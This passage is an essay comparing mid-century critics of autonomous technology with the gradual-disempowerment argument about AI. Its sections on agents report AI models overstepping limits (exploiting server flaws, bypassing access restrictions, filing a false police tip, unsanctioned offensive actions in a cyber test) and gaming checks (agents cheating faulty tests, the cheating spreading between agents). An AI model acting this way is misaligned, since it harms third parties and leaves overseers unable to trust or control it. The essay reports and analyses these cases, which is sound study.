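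Ellul's prediction about democracy is easier to test. *Technique and Control* describes his view that democracy retreats as technique becomes dominant. Elections, courts, constitutions and speeches about freedom might remain, but experts would hold the power. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed 44 of 148 countries as free in 1973 and 89 of 192 in 2005. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s, after three decades of some of the fastest industrial growth in history. Ellul's view implies that they should have become less democratic.

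Democracy has since declined. Freedom House recorded a worldwide decline in freedom every year from 2006 to 2024, although the number of free countries fell only slightly. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden estimated that 72 percent of the world's population lived under autocracies in 2024, the highest share since 1978. The two findings differ partly because V-Dem no longer considers India a democracy.

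Democracy's recent retreat could be the start of the decline Ellul predicted. But it followed three decades of democratic progress, during which computers, television and professional administration were all spreading. Ellul's defenders have to explain why the steady decline he expected paused for a generation. They might say that the new democracies were democratic in name only, but Ellul gave no way to tell such democracies from real ones. South Korea's democracy seems real, since its National Assembly impeached two presidents, in 2016 and 2024, and its Constitutional Court removed both from office.

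Ellul also predicted that the coming technical kind of totalitarian state would give up torture, because torture is wasteful, unreliable and likely to provoke resistance. The Chinese government's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang suggests that such a state can use torture alongside more efficient methods. From 2017, police there used software that combined surveillance data to pick out people for investigation, and the authorities detained perhaps a million. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office found the allegations of torture in the camps credible.

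### Were these really predictions?

One early reviewer, a sociologist quoted by The New Atlantis, complained that Ellul's thesis could not be falsified because it was largely true by definition. That is a fair criticism of his central claim about technique, but his claims about planning, parliaments and the bomb were specific enough that events could have refuted them.

Ellul's defenders include his translator, John Wilkinson, who thought Ellul deliberately took everything to an absurd extreme for the sake of clarity. Another defender, Katherine Temple, writing about his sociology in 1980, argued that he described society as already machine-like only to show where people's present desires would lead. Ellul himself wrote in the foreword that he was extrapolating, that events might prove him wrong, and that things would go as he described only if man did not "pull himself together". Mumford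 likewise said he was giving a warning.

This defence works for Mumford because he thought people could still redesign their technology around human purposes. A treaty on ozone or a law on clean air is the kind of change he wanted. If his warning helped bring about such measures, he deserves credit for the fact that it did not come true.

The conditional reading is a bigger problem for Ellul. If people did pull themselves together in 1970 and 1987, they did so through legislators, scientific panels, emissions tests and trade sanctions, which he would have classed as further techniques and expected to tighten the system's hold. If these can change the outcome, then it was not "vanity to pretend" that people could check or guide technology. The conditional reading therefore protects his predictions by giving up the claim that made them interesting. It also doesn't account for the failure of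 central planning, since Soviet planners did not fail because people had risen up against efficiency.

Another reply is that Ellul wrote theological books as counterweights to his sociological ones, and lamented that nobody read them together. The sociological books describe a closed system, to which the theological ones add a freedom that comes from outside it, through Christian faith. Anyone who reads both will find him less gloomy. But the negotiators at Montreal relied on chemistry and national self-interest, so faith was evidently not the only way out of the system.

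The New Atlantis, which is sympathetic to Ellul, concedes that it is sometimes unclear whether he is reporting facts, drawing out the logic of technique or doing both, and says this may be the book's most serious weakness. It is the most serious, because we can learn from a failed prediction only if we know its author meant it as one.

### What this means for gradual disempowerment

The failure of central planning barely weakens the later argument by Kulveit and colleagues, who think markets could disempower people at least as easily as planners could. The absence of a single centre doesn't weaken the argument either, because it doesn't require one. Their account is close to Winner's picture of several powerful systems pressing their demands on the state.

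They can also explain why people's lives improved, since companies and governments still needed people during these decades and had reasons to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. The Soviet old guard's coup attempt in August 1991, for example, failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. On this view, we should expect seventy years of improvement before AI replaces people, and we can infer little from it about what comes afterwards.

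That explanation is plausible, but it could account for any amount of good news, so a better test would look at people who became less needed during those same decades. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton found that life expectancy among American adults without a university degree began to fall after about 2010, while graduates' life expectancy kept rising until the pandemic. By then, employers' demand for less-educated workers had been falling for decades, which fits the argument. But other rich countries also lost factory jobs without a comparable rise in deaths, and the United States had an opioid epidemic and no universal health insurance. Losing economic value seems to make people vulnerable, but how badly they suffer depends a good deal on politics.

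The record on regulation is a more serious problem for Kulveit and colleagues. Workers did not strike over spray cans, and children with lead in their blood had no labour to withhold. Scientists measured the harm, campaigners publicised it and governments acted against some very large companies. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these governments still depended on the children's parents as voters, workers and taxpayers. That is true, but this protection is less direct than a worker's threat to quit, and it shows that people can use their influence on behalf of others who have none.

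The abandoned technologies are the strongest evidence against the argument. Gradual disempowerment requires companies and governments to keep replacing people even when many of those involved would rather not. Congress, electricity companies and the manufacturers of CFCs each stopped doing something they knew how to do. People were still needed then, and they are still needed now, while companies and governments are deciding how far to replace them, so whatever leverage made those refusals possible is available for these decisions too.

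AI will probably be harder to refuse than any of these technologies. A small number of companies made CFCs, and they could sell substitutes to the same customers. An airline without supersonic aircraft was at no disadvantage if its rivals had none either. AI is useful to almost every business and army, and scientists cannot detect its use by sampling the air, as they can with CFCs. The biological weapons convention may therefore be a better guide than the ozone treaty when governments regard AI as a military technology. Governments worried mainly about jobs, prices or the quality of public services have more room to refuse it than Ellul thought possible.

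## Do AI agents make technological autonomy literal?

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools with little supervision. Unlike spray cans and reactors, which did nothing until somebody used them, an agent can keep working after the person who started it has left. "Autonomous technology" may therefore seem to have changed from a metaphor into a literal description.

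But the word "autonomous" has two meanings. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can choose and carry out steps by itself. Ellul, Mumford and Winner claimed that nobody could direct the whole system of people and machines.

Machine autonomy and technological autonomy can each exist without the other. NASA's Perseverance rover picks its own way around the rocks on Mars because radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Engineers still decide where it should go, and Congress could end the mission by refusing to fund it. A snowmobile makes no decisions, yet the Skolt herders could not go back to skis once their neighbours had bought snowmobiles.

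The two can also occur together. On 6 May 2010 a fund company used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-market futures, and American share prices plunged within minutes. High-frequency trading programs passed the contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds. For a short time nobody was directing the market. Then a five-second pause that the exchange had built into its software halted the slide in futures, and prices largely recovered.

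Winner knew that his subject invited a charge of animism, the belief that objects have lives and wills of their own, and he discussed it for fourteen pages. His argument did not depend on animism. He denied that the car in his comparison "literally drives itself". A person still drives it, although the driver's goals have adapted to the car.

Some cars now literally drive themselves, and Waymo runs them as taxis in several American cities. This hardly affects Winner's argument, because the passenger still chooses the destination and people in Phoenix needed cars just as much when humans drove them.

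### What agents have done by themselves

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, describes four kinds of action that the company's Claude models had taken without anyone intending them. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

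One of the forms was for information about a homicide. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The tip went to the Philadelphia police and was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

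Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more serious case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

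A belief that everything was part of the simulation may not fully explain the model's behavior. In an assessment of other cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that the setting was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. But in those incidents the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, except when they tried to stop the task altogether, and they did not hide evidence or try to work with other agents.

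These agents chose their means badly, but they were pursuing ends that people had chosen. They were therefore not autonomous in the sense philosophers have used since Kant, which requires a being to give itself its own law. This is only partly reassuring, because Ellul's complaint was about technicians who considered nothing except the method, and an agent that treats an access restriction as one more obstacle to reaching the answer behaves much as he described.

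People also kept the power to stop these agents. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic could do this alone because the evaluations were its own. Cutting off agents that thousands of customers relied on would be much harder, especially if rival companies left theirs connected.

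### How much agents still need people

AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code. But the company found that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end.

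The 88 percent figure is good evidence that people remain necessary, but it doesn't measure how much they do. Someone who rewrites half the code and someone who adds a sentence of guidance could both count as having steered a change. The remaining 12 percent is also a lot of code at a company of Google's size.

Other tests suggest that agents do best on tasks that people have already defined. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method that would match one researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the published method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed three-quarters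 of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression from the October report. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, since AI might contribute substantially to a new model without speeding up the whole process, and the lab's methods may have changed since October. But Kavukcuoglu is not a neutral source, because he was explaining his own lab's success.

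He also disclosed that DeepMind's agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model, according to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026). The lab has not said how large that part is. Deciding which experiments get scarce computing is a research manager's job, so giving it to agents matters more to the question of lost control than how much code they write.

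### Cheating that spreads between agents

The older critics worried about results that emerge from a whole group without anyone directing them, whereas an agent that misbehaves alone is a problem for whoever runs it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether groups of agents could produce such a result. Most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

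Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. If the right answer was 7, for example, the test might require 8. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report that the task was impossible. A cheating agent made its code return the wrong answer that the test required.

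Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared file that showed each teammate's previous code and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone saw that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and did not see the sentence.

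Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the file still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents took the cheats as permission and also learned a working method from them.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Nothing was labelled "accepted". The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

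This is close to what the older critics described, with software in place of people. Nobody told the agents to copy one another, and the same model with the same instructions behaved very differently when other agents were present. A developer who tested each agent separately would have missed most of the cheating.

But the experiments also show how much a system's designers can change its agents' behavior. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the file included a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12 percent after three rounds instead of reaching 30 percent. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Another company's model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

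The results come from one narrow kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But cheating also spread without being planted when Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, the trick spread in 27 minutes, and about a quarter of the agents reported it, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026). Vaid notes that the agents that objected had no tools to stop the cheating.

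### Has the autonomous-technology thesis come true?

One could argue that AI agents have made the old thesis of autonomous technology true for the first time. Until recently, "technology did this" was always shorthand for people doing things with technology. Now a company's software can send the police a false statement, and the company may not find out until two months later.

That is a real change, but it makes a different thesis true from the one Ellul and Winner held. They thought the whole technological system had already escaped human direction when offices still used typewriters and filing cabinets, so agents can't be what made them right. Nor does an agent that fills in a form without permission show that the whole system is out of control, because a company may still be able to withdraw the agent. The incidents would support the older claim only if companies knew about such behaviour,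 wanted to stop using the agents and found that they couldn't afford to.

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think that agents change little. They argue that disempowerment can happen without agentic action by AI systems. A bank could replace its loan officers with a formula that only produces a score, and applicants would lose the chance to explain themselves to a person who might bend a rule.

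"Gradual Disempowerment" correctly argues that people could lose power without any AI seeking it. But the argument also requires AI to fill nearly every role that people now fill, and most jobs consist largely of taking action. Software that only answers questions needs someone to ask them, read the answers and act on them. That person can refuse, go on strike or call a newspaper. Gradual disempowerment could begin with tools like the bank's formula, but it is hard to see how it could get far without agents.

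A third view is that talk of autonomy hides the people who own and design the machines. Winner quotes two lines from the 1960s that illustrate the disagreement. The poet Allen Ginsberg described people as "caught in the giant machine", which has no obvious owner, whereas the Black Panther party's slogan, "The spirit of the people is greater than the man's technology", identifies "the man" as the owner.

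The slogan fits the incidents better, because Anthropic trained Claude and chose where to run it, and the British testers left the internet connection on. Companies also have an interest in obscuring who is responsible. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong advice about fares, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay.

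But an owner can be responsible for an agent without controlling it. A court can hold an airline responsible for a chatbot that the airline cannot reliably steer, just as it can hold a man responsible for his dog. In a market where thousands of firms run agents that react to one another, knowing who owns each agent doesn't reveal anyone who controls the market. Naming the owners is the right way to decide who should pay for damage, but it doesn't settle whether they could have acted differently without losing their business to a competitor, which is the subject of Dafoe's account of competition.

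### Who sets the pace?

All three views leave open how fast agents will move into people's jobs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

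The contrast between OpenAI's results and those of Owen and Bye fits that description. So does a complaint from software companies that agents now write code faster than people can review it. In *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) calls this a human bottleneck.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, societies and their institutions have more time to respond than AI capabilities alone would suggest. This is a serious objection to the idea that disempowerment might take only a few years, but a weaker objection to the idea that change is moving in that direction. Human reviewers have some influence over a company because they can slow it down, but the delay gives a manager a reason to let an agent do the reviewing, as well as a reason to hire more reviewers.

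Competition will often favour the agent. But a regulator, an insurer or a court may require the reviewers, and then the company cannot remove them just because they are slow. Hospitals, banks and government departments have many such requirements, while a small software firm has few. The pace that Kapoor and colleagues expect will therefore probably vary a good deal between industries and depend on whether legislators keep the requirements.

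### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Later in November 2026, leaders of the AI companies publicly debated whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand over that power, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

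Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reported that DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu said Google would never fully give up human oversight.

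Amodei's distinction holds for any one task, since letting software drive a taxi doesn't give it authority over the city. But governing consists mostly of tasks. Suppose a benefits office lets an agent check whether applicants qualify. A year later another agent calculates the payments, and then a third handles appeals, because the backlog is long and the agent is more consistent than the staff. The minister still signs the annual report, and no one ever proposed that AI should govern the poor, but an applicant may never again deal with an official who could make an exception.

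Promises to keep people in charge don't address this either, because the minister is in charge, at least formally. She can overrule the agents, but only if she learns that something is wrong and still employs people who know how to fix it. The executives were arguing about a deliberate transfer of power, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about one that could happen without anyone announcing it, even if all the executives kept their promises.

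### What agents add

AI agents matter to the older argument because they can do the jobs for which Mumford's megamachine and Winner's enterprises needed people, including supervising others. Vaid's reviewer was an agent, and agents manage part of DeepMind's computing budget. Earlier machines mostly replaced a worker's muscles or a particular calculation, and a person still decided what to do next.

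This could turn people from captive parts of the system into dispensable ones and weaken the implicit alignment that comes from institutions needing them. It has not happened yet, and the 88 percent figure suggests it was still far off at one of the most automated companies in the world. A drop in that figure would be a better warning than another agent breaking into a website, because it would mean the company needed fewer of its staff.

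An AI agent can fill a human role without always being obedient. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied a teammate's accepted cheat, and an agent trained to refuse unlawful orders might protect the public in some of the ways that a stubborn official does. But the company that trains an agent influences what it will refuse, whereas an official decides that for herself. A government whose police refuse to fire on a crowd has to persuade them or back down, but it can look for another supplier if its software refuses.

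## What remedies did the critics propose, and what became of them?

Ellul and Mumford put most of their hope in people who refuse, such as an official who won't carry out an order or a family that won't buy a car. Other critics proposed smaller tools, temporary shutdowns and public inquiries. Several of these remedies worked on a small scale, but none changed the direction of technology as a whole. Competition was a common reason, though some remedies lost political support and others were hardly tried.

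### Refusal and withdrawal

In essays from the 1970s and early 1980s, Ellul recommended an ethics of "non-power", which means choosing not to do something you are able to do. A country that declines to build an atomic bomb is practising non-power only if it could have built one. Otherwise it is merely powerless. His model was Jesus, who says in Matthew's Gospel that he could call on twelve legions of angels, but lets himself be arrested. Ellul thought people could break with technique only by setting limits on their own abilities.

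But Ellul had also argued that people who keep to moral methods lose to people who use efficient ones. Those who practice non-power accept that loss instead of preventing it. This is a coherent religious position, but it could protect a whole society only if the society's rivals chose it too.

Besides abstaining, Ellul campaigned in the 1970s with his friend Bernard Charbonneau against a government plan to develop the Aquitaine coast for mass tourism. The government built some of the resorts and dropped other parts of the plan, including a canal between the coastal lakes. It is hard to tell how much the campaign influenced these decisions.

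Mumford ended *The Myth of the Machine* by saying that the gates of the technocratic prison would open "as soon as we choose to walk out". He recommended small acts of withdrawal, such as slowing down and buying less, and hoped people would return to democratic technics, with small workshops under local control. He had lived in a farmhouse in Amenia, New York, since the 1930s, but earned much of his living by writing for national magazines.

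He had more effect when he joined other people. In 1958 he backed residents of Greenwich Village who wanted to stop the city planner Robert Moses from running a bigger road through Washington Square Park. The city closed the existing road to cars for a trial period. The traffic jams that officials had predicted in the surrounding streets did not appear, and the closure became permanent.

Winner was not convinced by Mumford's small-scale technics, because the world that had supported the old crafts was gone. He was harsher about the counterculture of the late 1960s. Its members had mostly changed their clothes and music but thought they had left the system, and he wrote that managers were soon wearing bell-bottoms and medallions too.

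The Old Order Amish have had more success. Their congregations decide together which technologies to allow, partly by asking whether a device would make neighbours need one another less. Around 1910, Amish churches in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from the home. They later allowed shared telephones in sheds, where people could make necessary calls but would not sit and chat. The Amish population has grown from a few thousand in 1900 to about 400,000, because families are large and most children stay.

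Even the Amish have had to make some concessions to competition. When dairies began to insist on milk from refrigerated bulk tanks, the Lancaster churches accepted the tanks but had farmers cool them with diesel engines instead of grid electricity. The Amish also live in a country whose army defends them, and whose courts and legislators have exempted them from high school and Social Security. Under Dafoe's theory of competition, a group can refuse useful technologies for a long time if somebody else protects it from rivals, but the United States has no such protector and so could not copy the Amish.

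### Technology as legislation

Winner approached the problem through Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. In the novel, unlike the films, the creature is gentle at first. Victor Frankenstein, horrified by his own success, runs out of the laboratory and makes no arrangements for the creature, which becomes violent only after people reject it. Winner thought modern societies abandon their inventions in much the same way, so he wanted people to take care of technology rather than renounce it.

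Most reformers of the 1970s wanted legislation to govern technology, with experts predicting its risks, economists pricing them and politicians sharing out the costs fairly. Winner argued that technology is itself a form of legislation, because roads, power systems and offices determine how people live as firmly as statutes do, usually without any debate. He compared the public's silence to the founding fathers sleeping through the constitutional convention of 1787.

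Winner's best-known example, from a 1980 essay, is the bridges Robert Moses built over the Long Island parkways. They were too low for buses, and Winner wrote that this kept poor and black New Yorkers away from Jones Beach. In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out that the law already banned buses from the parkways, so the height of the bridges made little difference. Winner had chosen a bad example, but it does illustrate his point, because legislators could have lifted the ban quickly and the bridges would still have blocked buses.

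In 1977 Winner sketched some rules for better design. Ordinary people should be able to understand a technology and alter it later, the people it affects should help design it, and it should count as worse if it makes its users more dependent. But he presented these only as rules he could suggest, and admitted that they sounded utopian because existing systems were already in place.

Scandinavian trade unions tried the last of these ideas. From 1981 to 1985 the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union worked with computer scientists on UTOPIA, a project to design page-layout software that would use typographers' skills instead of replacing them. They tested a version at the Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet. Software designers still use some of the project's methods, such as trying out cheap mock-ups with future users. But the system never sold widely, and desktop publishing soon let editors lay out pages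 themselves. The typographers' influence over one product gave them no say over what other software companies offered their employers.

### Switching things off to learn from them

Winner's most original remedy was epistemological Luddism, in which people take a technical system out of use for a time to learn what it does to them. He was responding to the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who had written that people can tear down or modify technology at will. Winner called this "almost pure fantasy", since people add to technical systems far more often than they dismantle them, but he thought dismantling them would be worth trying.

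Winner suggested that a group might agree in advance to live without cars, television or telephones for a fixed period. Its members would note every discomfort and unmet need, which he compared to an addict's withdrawal symptoms. They would then decide whether to take the device back, and on what terms. People who wanted to reform a school or a company could disconnect one crucial link in its organisation and study the confusion that followed. The easiest version was to stop repairing systems as they broke down. Winner ruled out smashing equipment or endangering anybody.

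Winner thought nobody had practised this, except perhaps the social critic Paul Goodman. The trial closure of Washington Square came close, and researchers have since run proper experiments. Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the American elections of 2018. The users gained about an hour a day, felt slightly happier and held less polarised views, but they also knew less about the news. Afterwards, they used Facebook noticeably less than before. This closely matches what Winner hoped for, including the mixed result.

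San Francisco tested his advice about repairs by accident. In 1986 its voters rejected a plan to demolish the Embarcadero Freeway, an elevated road that cut the city off from its waterfront. An earthquake closed the road in 1989, people found that they could manage without it, and the city pulled it down in 1991 instead of repairing it. Even after that experience, people disagreed about removing the road. Merchants in Chinatown said the closure had cost them customers, and their anger helped to defeat the mayor in 1991.

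The method works best where the stakes are fairly low. Facebook users could go back whenever they liked, and drivers in San Francisco had other roads. Disconnecting a city's water supply or a hospital's records could kill people, which Winner's own rule forbids. The experiment is therefore most dangerous on the systems people depend on most, which were the ones that worried him. A law firm that gave up AI for a year might also learn a great deal but lose all its clients. The firms in an industry could avoid this by all switching off AI together for a week, but somebody would have to organise that and check that none of them cheated.

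### Smaller tools

The Austrian-born priest and social critic Ivan Illich wanted permanent limits on how powerful tools could become. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) he called a tool convivial if anybody could easily use it for their own purposes, as often or as seldom as they liked. He counted telephones and bicycles as convivial, but not motorways.

Illich thought that many tools are useful up to a point and then start to defeat their own purpose. He estimated that the typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year on his car, including time in traffic and time at work earning the money to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. That is less than five miles an hour, not much faster than walking. The calculation is a bit unfair, because it counts the hours worked to pay for the car but ignores the better-paid jobs farther from home that a car can put within reach. But it does show that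 a car's speed on the road can be much higher than its owner's average speed once all the time he spends on it is counted.

Illich wanted communities to vote for limits, such as holding motor traffic to about the speed of a bicycle. No country did so, because a country whose lorries travelled at 15 miles an hour would have to pay far more than its neighbours to move its food and exports.

His ideas also influenced computing. Lee Felsenstein, an engineer who ran meetings of the Homebrew Computer Club in California, used Illich's book as a guide to making computers that their users could understand and repair. Steve Wozniak showed the first Apple computer to the same club in 1976. Personal computers gave individuals a great deal of power, but most of the devices that descended from them are sealed and depend on a few companies' servers.

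E. F. Schumacher, an economist who had advised Britain's National Coal Board for twenty years, proposed a more practical remedy in *Small Is Beautiful* (1973). He compared technologies by the cost of equipment per worker. If a traditional tool in a poor country cost £1 per worker and modern machinery cost £1,000, he proposed an intermediate technology that cost about £100. With £1 million, a government could equip 1,000 people with modern machinery or 10,000 with the intermediate kind. The 1,000 might produce more, but Schumacher thought the other 9,000 needed work more urgently than the country needed the extra output.

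In 1966 Schumacher and his colleagues founded the Intermediate Technology Development Group, which still operates as Practical Action. Enthusiasts in rich countries adapted the idea as "appropriate technology", which covered solar heaters, windmills, compost toilets and small workshops. In 1976 California's governor, Jerry Brown, opened a state Office of Appropriate Technology, and the National Center for Appropriate Technology began work in Montana. President Carter had solar water heaters installed on the White House roof in 1979.

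The decline was quick. The Reagan administration cut spending on solar research, Brown's successor closed the California office in 1983, and the federal tax credit for home solar equipment expired at the end of 1985. Oil prices collapsed a few months later. The White House took the solar heaters down in 1986 while repairing the roof and did not put them back.

Winner assessed the movement that year in *The Whale and the Reactor*. He was sympathetic, but thought its members had acted as if they only had to build a better mousetrap and the world would come to their door. In his view, they built good devices but did little about the companies, laws and budgets that determined which energy systems the country would use. The criticism is fair, since the movement depended on subsidies that its opponents could cancel and had no large body of voters to defend them.

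The movement's later successes support him, because they depended on governments and large-scale industry. The India Mark II, a hand pump that villagers can maintain with modest training, has supplied water to many millions of people. It spread because UNICEF and the Indian government agreed on a standard design and ordered it in huge numbers. Solar panels, the movement's favourite technology, have become more than 99 percent cheaper since the mid-1970s, largely because of government subsidies and enormous Chinese factories.

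### Assessment before adoption

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to inform it about the likely effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. The OTA opened in 1974 and produced about 750 reports. By the time it closed, it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year.

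Some of the reports had a traceable effect. In 1983 the OTA found little scientific evidence that lie detectors could screen employees reliably, and Congress drew on this finding in a 1988 law that stopped most private employers from using them. But the office usually set out options without recommending one, which protected it from charges of bias and also meant that few legislators owed it a favor. After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, they wanted to cut Congress's own spending and chose the OTA as an example. Its supporters nearly saved it, but it closed in September 1995 because Congress stopped funding it, though Congress never repealed the law that created it.

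Competition had little to do with the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment. Closing it saved around 1 percent of the legislative branch's budget, and no foreign rival was gaining an advantage by going without research on subjects such as lie detectors. The office closed because its benefits were spread across the whole public and its opponents needed a symbol.

Winner had a deeper objection to such work, because he thought the decision to use a technology at all mattered far more than the rules for using it. He feared that regulation would amount to "a more elegant administrative facade". Clean-air laws later showed that he had underestimated what rules can do, but he was right that an office assigned to assess a technology's effects will seldom ask whether people want the way of life that comes with it.

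Denmark involved ordinary citizens in assessing technology. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament set up in 1986, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on genetic engineering in industry and farming. About 15 laypeople spent two weekends preparing, questioned experts in public for several days, and then wrote a report for parliament and the press. Parliament later excluded genetic engineering of animals from a national biotechnology research programme. A 1989 conference opposed food irradiation, except for dried spices, and parliament largely agreed.

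More than a dozen countries copied the format, but most did not get comparable results because their conferences had no close connection with a legislature. In Denmark the panels could influence what the state paid for and allowed, but not what foreign companies developed and sold elsewhere. In 2012 the Danish government withdrew the Board's regular funding, very roughly 10 million kroner a year, and the Board became an independent foundation that has to find its own commissions.

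David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why both kinds of assessment are so difficult. People can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive, a problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. When doctors warned about lead in petrol in 1925, for example, companies could have dropped it fairly easily, but the evidence was thin. By the time the evidence was strong, fifty years later, the world's refineries and car engines had been built around lead.

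Collingridge wanted decision-makers to assume they would be wrong, rather than count on better forecasts, and to prefer technologies they could correct cheaply. This is close to Winner's rule that people should be able to alter a technology later. It is good advice, but keeping an alternative available costs money. A hospital that wanted to be able to abandon its diagnostic software would have to keep employing and training doctors who could work without it, and a rival that dismissed those doctors would have lower costs.

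Such caution is not always a competitive disadvantage. The United States Naval Academy had largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, but brought the lessons back in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. Armed forces, banks and power companies may have similar reasons to keep some people who can work without AI. But there would be few of them, probably too few to give the rest of the population much leverage.

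### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

The four kinds of remedy that Kulveit and colleagues suggest for gradual disempowerment all have older counterparts.

| Proposal | Closest older remedy | Is the old obstacle still there? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how much influence people have | Technology assessment | Yes, since a finding forces nobody to act |
| Limit what AI may do or own | Illich's limits on tools | Yes, since those without limits gain an advantage |
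| Strengthen human institutions | Consensus conferences | Partly, since AI might help people keep up |
| Align whole social systems | Winner's search for new forms of technology | Yes, since nobody knows how to do it |

Their measures would include AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still make. These would help with the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because people would learn earlier that something was wrong. They would be more useful if a law required action when a measure reached a set level, much as banking rules restrict a bank's dividends when its capital falls too low. Otherwise they could end up like the OTA's reports.

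The second half of the dilemma is worse for gradual disempowerment than for leaded petrol. Removing the lead was expensive, but voters and legislators had as much power to insist on it in the 1970s as in 1925. If AI replaces people throughout the economy and the state, reversing this will become more expensive, and the people who want to reverse it will lose the means to do so.

The proposed limits include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI ownership of assets. Governments would also tax AI revenues, partly to subsidise human participation in important industries. Unlike the older remedies, these subsidies could give people an income without leverage. If the government pays a clerk to stay in an office that could run without her, nothing happens when she walks out. Subsidies would do more good if they kept people in jobs where they could still refuse to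 approve something, such as a payment or an arrest.

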